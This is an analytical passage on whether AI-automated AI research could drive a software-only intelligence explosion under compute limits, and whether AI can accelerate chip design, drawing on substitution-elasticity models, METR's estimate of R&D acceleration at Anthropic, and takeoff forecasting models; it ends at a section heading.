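AI that does AI research could speed up software progress without new chips. Better software would let a company run more automated researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers would improve the software again. If each round came sooner than the last, this would become a software-only intelligence explosion. The fifth premise of the hardware argument is that this can't happen, because researchers need compute for experiments and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many.

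The strictest version of that premise now looks wrong, because AI has apparently helped one leading company progress about twice as fast without its training compute growing any faster. It is much less clear whether a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up is possible on the same chips.

### Why researchers need experiments

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train models to find out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs.

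If a company splits its compute that way and each experiment uses 1% as much as the final run, it has enough compute for 900 experiments a year. With 300 researchers, that is three experiments each. If AI raises the number of researchers to 300,000, there is one experiment for every 333 of them. They could put far more thought into each experiment, but they couldn't run more experiments of that size.

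How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which σ is constant:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

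Take equal weights (γ = 0.5) and start with K and L both at 1, so that F is also 1. Then raise labour a thousandfold and leave compute alone. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 / 1,000)^(−1) ≈ 1.998

More labour can only shrink the second term towards zero, so research effort can never exceed 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)^2 ≈ 266

In this case there is no ceiling, and a millionfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 250,000-fold.

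The table gives more values, again with equal weights. The ceilings for elasticities below one match those Tom Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which treats F as the pace of software progress.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 4.9× | 6× |
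| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266× | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.71, it is 32 if compute has a weight of a quarter, 6 if the weight is a half, and 2 if it is three quarters. Nobody has measured these weights well for AI research.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Even without a ceiling, an explosion could fail because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, as

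dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Once AI can do all the work of human researchers, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies.

With the number of chips fixed, an explosion then requires:

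| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires φ to be above 1, a condition that is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, and nothing like that has happened in industries from farming to semiconductors. Whitfill and Wu therefore think a software-only explosion is implausible in this case.

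When σ is above 1, the condition reduces to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort eventually makes software 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling that started the process. If r is 0.5, they can run only 1.4 times as many, and progress slows.

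*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would be enough for an explosion. But if σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. The estimates would then fall short, assuming they measure the returns to labour and compute together. Davidson, by contrast, considered returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion at σ = 1.

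### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. If compute can easily replace staff, a company should buy much more of it when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In their model, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible follows

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It was estimated at 2.58 from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. At that value, labour is a good substitute for compute, and limited compute does not put a ceiling on research.

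Whitfill and Wu then measured compute instead by how many experiments nearly as large as the largest training run a company could run, because experiments may have to grow along with the largest models to be informative. More efficient algorithms don't raise this number, because they improve the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

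Both estimates start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, this would mean companies paid more because they couldn't do without the experiments.

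The data on experiments are too weak to decide between the two. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, though that paper may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. The fixed ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong.

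There is still one argument for the estimate that accounts for the size of training runs. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for size shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The raw-compute estimate is also less stable than it first appears. It stayed above one in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one means there is a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 325 times the starting pace, too high to matter early on.

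### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only explosion would "fizzle out" before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson took this argument to imply that progress could be at most about six times as fast as it is now, with diminishing returns slowing it further, and gave several reasons to doubt the argument.

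Economists usually measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands or more. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise within days or weeks.

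Manufacturing data also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A small survey that Davidson cites gives a rough estimate of how much ability matters. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

**Smaller experiments** are Davidson's most direct answer to the shortage of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, but Davidson answers that researchers could learn to extrapolate from smaller ones. He also points out that algorithms have kept improving for a decade even though training runs have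 grown faster than the world's supply of compute, leaving room for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments.

That history is weaker evidence than it seems. The leading companies' share of the world's compute was growing, so the number of large experiments they could run may not have fallen. Small experiments could also miss methods that, like the Transformer, help most in large training runs.

**Better choice of experiments** would produce more progress from the same compute. AI researchers could think longer about which ideas to test, design the tests more carefully and stop failing runs early. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It did at least as well as the human researcher 51%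 of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Faster code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. AI is also best at this kind of work, because a program can check whether the new code is faster and gives the same result. But the gains can run out quickly. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, code that already gets 50% of what a chip can deliver can become at most twice as fast. If AI greatly speeds up one part of training but not another, the slower part soon takes up most of the training time. Progress would then speed up for a while and slow down again, which the paper calls a growth spurt.

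Davidson argues more broadly that only one route has to work. Companies might get most of their gains from better data, or from tools that help existing models do more. A sceptic has to show that a lack of compute would block every route.

With so many options, Davidson found it implausible that unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the limit was below 30 times. He conceded that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low limit. He preferred a σ between 0.83 and 1, where a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10 to 32 times. Compute would then seriously constrain progress only later in an explosion.

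Even so, he put the chance of an explosion at only 10% to 40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At a threefold gain a year, software improvements would take more than ten years to produce that much growth.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors.

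To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

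The figure doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now take none. The whole job would then take 74% as long, which makes it only

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since supervision takes time. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, as The Decoder reported. There is also an obvious weakness in having Claude grade its own role, even with a separate copy doing the grading.

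AI could take over the research tasks that only people can do now and still be held back by a shortage of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI might take over those tasks, but explicitly leaves out a shortage of compute for experiments. Even if automation is fast enough for an intelligence explosion in such a model, limited hardware could still prevent one.

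### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Better evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

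The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

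METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so this didn't test what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which is needed to test premise 5.

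Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling implies for researchers' productivity. Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which hasn't sped up, so software has to progress more than twice as fast to double the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software used to improve tenfold, software now has to progress

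(2 × ln 50 − ln 5) / ln 10 ≈ 2.7

times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that σ is 1. Research labour must then have increased by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra raises her own estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

The same calculation shows which bottlenecks would be inconsistent with METR's estimate. With equal weights, a 2.7-fold speed-up takes about 5 times as much labour if σ is 2, 7 times if σ is 1, and 14 times if σ is 0.71, the manufacturing value. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. A doubling driven by AI is therefore hard to reconcile with the tightest bottlenecks, but compatible with the elasticity Epoch AI used. If the true speed-up was 1.4-fold, tighter bottlenecks would be compatible too.

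We could narrow this down if we knew how much research labour has increased. Cotra cites informal reports by Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold gain, which lies between the values for σ = 1 and σ = 0.71. But such reports are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

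Before METR's report, estimates of the labour needed for a doubling differed widely. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about 40-fold if staff had become four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed about fivefold and put the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. If the twelvefold reports are even roughly right, Anthropic had overestimated how much its researchers would be held back by compute.

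### From a faster pace to an explosion

An explosion requires each improvement in AI to raise research productivity enough to bring the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each additional point on Epoch AI's index. The actual gain had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles every five points at 15% and every eight at 9%. The calculation is rough and dates from September, before METR's report. According to the paper, the gain had been increasing.

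In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He thinks the findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views, but that compute could still plausibly become a constraint a bit later. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

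Slower chip progress would hold back automated research whatever the value of σ, because AI researchers run on chips too. A company with less compute can run fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, dividing both inputs by the same number divides research effort by that number.

After five years, a company with a fixed power supply would have 2.4 times as much compute at the original pace of Koomey's law as at the slower pace. With less compute, its AI researchers would make progress up to 2.4 times more slowly at any given level of software. If the conditions for an explosion were met, an explosion that would have taken five months could take a year. The slowdown would not change those conditions, because they depend on σ and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, not on how much compute the company starts with.

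## Whether AI can speed up hardware progress

Automated researchers could also design better chips, or work with robots to build more of them. The sixth premise of the hardware argument is that neither would bring back fast hardware progress. AI has already cut some design tasks from months to hours and improved individual circuits, but nobody has shown that it has made a whole chip much more energy-efficient. Even a very good design takes about two years to go from finished layout to mass production, so hardware can't improve within weeks, as software might.

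### From an idea to a data centre

Engineers first decide how a chip will divide up its work. They then write code that describes what each circuit computes and stores on each tick of the chip's clock, check it for mistakes, and turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. Sending the layout to the factory is called tape-out. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Checking the design often accounts for more than half the cost, because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and engineers can't fix mistakes in a finished chip.

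OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long the steps of a very fast chip project take. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

| Step | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the team and designing the chip | mostly thinking, plus simulation | 16 months, to November 2025 |
| Making the first samples | physical | about 6 months |
| Testing and programming the samples | both | 3 months to the first published results |
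| First use in data centres | physical | planned for the end of 2026 |
| Most of the scheduled output | physical | planned for the end of 2027 |

OpenAI (2026) advertised a nine-month design time, but ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that this count starts with the first circuit code.

A chip project takes about 41 months from the first hires to most of the output, and 25 of those months come after the design is sent for manufacturing (tape-out). If AI did all the design work instantly, the project would still take 25 months, making it only about 1.6 times as fast. If a company also needs a new leading-edge factory, building it takes four to five years.

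As with construction delays, a long wait for each chip doesn't necessarily mean slow growth, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI was already developing its second chip and planning its third when it published results for the first. With faster design, a company could tape out a new chip every few months, and each would arrive two years after its tape-out. Its designers would then have to start new chips before they knew how well the previous ones worked.

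### Where AI has saved time

One of the largest savings is at Nvidia, which has to redraw up to 3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers combine into a chip, whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process. Eight people used to spend ten months on this, and an AI system now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, still thinks AI is "a long way" from designing chips on its own. Nvidia also runs design software on its own new processors, where two of the main checking programs run 1.5 times as fast (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026)).

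OpenAI credits the speed of its nine-month chip project partly to its models and partly to the experience of its partner Broadcom. AI seems to have saved less time than the nine-month figure suggests. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said AI took weeks off the schedule.

Faster design improves efficiency only indirectly. At the slower pace of Koomey's law, if every new chip arrived six months sooner, the chips on sale at any date would be about 14% more efficient, but this would be a one-time gain.

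AI agents can now carry out most of the design process for a simple chip. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word description of a basic processor, and it produced a finished layout in 12 hours. Nobody has manufactured the processor, but in simulation it was about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

Harder designs take a lot of work to check because they can pass one set of tests and fail another. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to design circuits that run language models, and recorded 9,136 attempts. When they retested 69 designs that had passed every check, 45 failed under new conditions. More than a third of attempts to speed up a correct design ended without a correct design. Many errors were in stored values that affect the output only several steps later, so a short test misses them.

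Telling the agents where the first wrong stored value was, instead of only that the output was wrong, raised their success rate by 25 to 47 percentage points. Their limits may therefore come partly from their tools, which engineers can improve quickly.

### Where AI has saved energy

The longest-running dispute about AI-designed chips concerns AlphaChip, a Google system that learns by trial and error where to place the blocks of a chip. Good placement shortens the wires, which saves energy. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the results as "superhuman" and says Google used them in three generations of its TPUs.

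*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) argued from two independent evaluations that Google's AlphaChip method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older search technique. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that one of these evaluations had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. They added that AlphaChip's lead over human experts had grown with each TPU generation. Outsiders can't check that lead, and Google didn't provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't show that its layouts are better than those of human experts, because a tool that produced adequate layouts in hours instead of weeks would also be useful.

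Nvidia gives clearer figures for small circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the company's redrawn cells match or beat human designs on area, power and speed. Another system designs arithmetic circuits that Dally rates 20% to 30% better than human ones. The effect on a whole chip is much smaller. If such circuits use a fifth of a chip's energy and AI cuts that by a quarter, the chip uses 5% less energy, equal to a little over two months of progress at the slower pace of Koomey's law.

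Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions, also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU (Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025)). By the following year, Google was using the agent regularly in TPU design (Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026)). Google gave no energy figures for the circuit change or the later design work.

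The company did publish figures for AlphaEvolve's work on existing chips. The agent made one kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation, 23% faster. This shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, which implies the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. If power stayed constant, training also used 1% less energy, which equals about two weeks of efficiency gains at the slower pace.

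Jalapeño's gains were also larger for a single component than for a whole unit. ServeTheHome reports that AI improved one type of multiplier by 56%, while the area of the chip's matrix unit shrank by 10%. Shan and colleagues add that AI reduced the area of another set of arithmetic units by 8% and that the AI-assisted blocks used less power, though OpenAI didn't say how much less.

The whole Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Most of that gain probably has causes other than AI. Jalapeño uses newer memory and only has to run trained models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin, made with the same TSMC process, a fairer comparison. A revised Jalapeño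 should perform about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, roughly the same as the 1,800-watt version of Rubin.

Jalapeño still beat Rubin's best public results in tokens per megawatt, which suggests that Jalapeño wastes less time waiting for data. But OpenAI supplied the measurements. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but the tests covered only single questions, not long tasks by agents. Some of the advantage may also come from AI-written kernels, which ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts on selected parts of one model.

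### What more research effort could buy

Keeping chips improving at the same pace has taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the research spending of semiconductor companies by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers that spending could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Narrower and broader counts of the spending give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

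Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling needed

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

times as much research effort as the one before, or 14% more. Suppose the same pattern holds for energy efficiency, which now doubles every 2.6 years. Returning to the original 1.57 years would at first take about 1.7 times today's effort. After ten years at that pace, or 6.4 doublings, it would take

(2.6 / 1.57) × 1.14^6.4 ≈ 3.8

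times today's effort. If AI can quadruple chip research, this calculation says it could restore the original Koomey's law for about a decade.

The table shows what would happen if research effort rose suddenly and then stayed constant. The first doubling takes 2.6 years divided by the factor by which effort rises, and each later doubling takes 14% longer than the one before.

| Research effort compared with today | Time to first doubling | Efficiency gain designed in five years |
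|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.6 years | 3.5× |
| 2× | 1.3 years | 10× |
| 4× | 8 months | about 50× |
| 10× | 3 months | about 1,000× |

The last figure is higher than CMOS chips are likely to reach, so with ten times the effort, physics would limit progress before diminishing returns did.

These results are surprising because people usually cite Bloom and colleagues as evidence that progress is slowing. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips had already become about 32 million times as dense, so it isn't odd that the next doubling takes more researchers. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, compared with an estimated 1.2 to 1.9 times for software on the same measure. Falling returns are therefore a poor reason to think that AI can't speed up chip design.

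Other parts of the calculation are more doubtful. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on laboratory equipment and materials, which AI researchers wouldn't increase just by thinking. If equipment and thought count equally and are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), unlimited thinking would only double the effective research effort. The second row of the table would then be the most that AI could achieve without more laboratories. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. In the version of this effect that Bloom and colleagues test, a tenfold increase in researchers counts as only a 5.6-fold increase.

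Energy efficiency may also respond less to research than density does. Research effort kept rising after 2000, yet efficiency improved more slowly because leakage stopped engineers from lowering the voltage. More researchers might find a way around that, but the density record isn't enough to estimate how many it would take.

### Whether factories are the real limit

Vinding's second model of growth leads to an objection to this whole approach. In that model, the tools people already have largely determine which tools they can build next. An AI that knew exactly how to make a better transistor would still need extremely precise machines, pure materials and a factory, each of which depends on other specialised suppliers.

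Companies can make chips more efficient by improving their design, without new factories. Nvidia's switch to matrix units, for example, raised efficiency roughly fourfold. Jalapeño is a more recent example. Shan and colleagues report that its revised version should do about 25% more work per watt than the first, a gain that would take ten months at the slower pace of Koomey's law. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to that revision, and first versions of a chip usually have more room for improvement than later ones. Koomey expects further gains from better software, better chip architecture and smaller switches, provided that companies change how they organise their work.

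Vinding's objection is stronger over longer periods. Smaller transistors have been the main source of lasting efficiency gains, and making them requires new machines. Much of the remaining room for improvement in CMOS also depends on lower voltages and shorter wires, which designers can't get by rearranging circuits on an old manufacturing process. So AI could probably speed up efficiency gains for several years through design alone, but after that factories would have to change too.

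The second feedback loop, building more chips, doesn't need better designs at all. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 an hour. At Colossus's hardware cost of about $35,000 per chip, the $18 profit would pay for another chip in

$35,000 / $18 ≈ 1,940 hours

or less than three months. The new chips could then earn money for still more. Forethought estimates that this loop could expand chip production about 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy on Earth.

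The bottleneck would then be factories rather than money. Profits could pay to double the number of chips every three months, but that helps little if a new factory takes four years to build. The additional chips would also need proportionally more electricity.

Robots might speed up factory construction, but so far AI has helped mostly with the intellectual work of developing hardware. One of the few examples closer to manufacturing comes from Substrate, a company that used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Google DeepMind reports that the simulations run several times faster, but it does not report an increase in chip production.

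In the meantime, chipmakers could use more of their existing factories for AI chips. If AI chips really used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2025, using all of those lines would raise output 10- to 20-fold without new factories, as long as memory and packaging kept up. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that spare capacity would last about three years.

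## How much the pace of hardware changes takeoff forecasts

Takeoff models combine hardware, spending, software and automation to simulate how fast AI improves as it takes over more of the work. In these models, a slowdown as large as the one in Koomey's law delays the main milestones by about two years at most, as long as developers keep adding chips and power. If compute stops growing, the delay can run to decades, unless software keeps improving without more compute.

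A typical takeoff model repeats the same steps for each short period of simulated time:

1. Better chips and higher spending increase the compute that developers have.
2. Compute multiplied by the quality of software gives effective compute.
3. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of research tasks.
4. AI's work adds to research effort, which improves the software and, in some models, the chips.

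The next period then starts with more effective compute. How much hardware matters to a forecast depends mainly on whether the forecast includes AI improving chips, and on how easily extra researchers can substitute for the compute used in experiments.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He guessed that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In the model,

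effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up. In Davidson's simplest calculation, where AI does none of the research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. This falls to 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about 8 years.

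| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary | 3 |

The last row hides a wide range: 10% of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and 10% took more than 12.5.

Hardware enters this model as price-performance, not energy efficiency. If FLOP per dollar grows 35% a year, as Epoch AI once estimated, it contributes about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Without any chip progress, the simple calculation gives

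4 / (0.5 − 0.13) ≈ 10.8 years

instead of 8. If the slowdown in Koomey's law reduced growth in FLOP per dollar by the full factor of 1.19 a year, the answer would be 9.4 years. Even that is too pessimistic, because electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of compute. The full model might react more strongly, since in it AI also speeds up chip research. Anyone can try other values in the online version described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

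Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Developers got the extra compute mostly by spending more, not through a sudden improvement in chip efficiency.

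### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence. In the group's model, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The forecasters set the growth rates of compute and the human workforce in advance. AI never designs or builds chips in the model, so the sixth premise of the hardware argument is true by assumption.

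When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder became five years later. It attributed about one of those years to slower expected growth in compute and staff, and about another to counting compute for experiments, which the old model had left out. These figures come from comparing two versions of a model, and the first combines compute with staff, so they give only a rough idea of how much slower hardware would delay the forecast date.

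Compute matters more once AI does all the research. With the group's median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. The tenth doubling would then take about five times as long as the first. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling is faster than the last. If each took 70% as long as the one before and the first took six months, the whole series would fit into

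6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

In some of the other simulations, the explosion fizzles out and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers get more compute.

The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance at 60%, partly because AI might also automate chip research and production. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model by including the training runs that developers need before they can use better algorithms.

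Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic made these forecasts out of date. The report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive forecast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). All the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, so there is reason to be cautious about the new date too.

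If the 2027 forecast is right, the slowdown in Koomey's law has almost no time to affect the outcome, since a year at the slower pace sets a developer back by only about 40 days.

### What happens when compute slows in a simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives the results. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has only eight. Research output in it is

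R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 0.9, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. Research improves software, which gets harder to improve as it advances, and f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

Kwa assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly. In the median result, AI automates 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Kwa tested how this date changes with each parameter but didn't report a run with slower compute growth. The table below gives approximate results from solving the equations with several rates of compute growth from January 2026, using the middle of each of Kwa's ranges.

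| Growth in compute | 99% of tasks automated | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's assumption (2.6-fold a year at first) | early 2033 | – |
| Lower by a factor of 1.19 a year (2.2-fold at first) | early 2035 | 2 years |
| Half the growth rate (1.6-fold at first) | 2040 | 7 years |
| None | after 2050 | more than 17 years |

The second row corresponds to the slowdown in Koomey's law if developers don't add power to make up for it. In the last row, AI has automated only about 85% of research tasks by 2050.

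Stopping compute does so much damage here because Kwa gives it about three quarters of the weight in research. With the middle values, α is about 0.21. Going from 50% to 99% automation puts 50 times as many people on each remaining task, but this raises research output by a factor of only

50^0.21 ≈ 2.3

No combination of values within Kwa's ranges produces a software-only explosion. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research, and noted that takeoff could be faster if AI developed superhuman research taste. The last row therefore shows what follows if the fifth premise is true, but isn't evidence for the premise itself.

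### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

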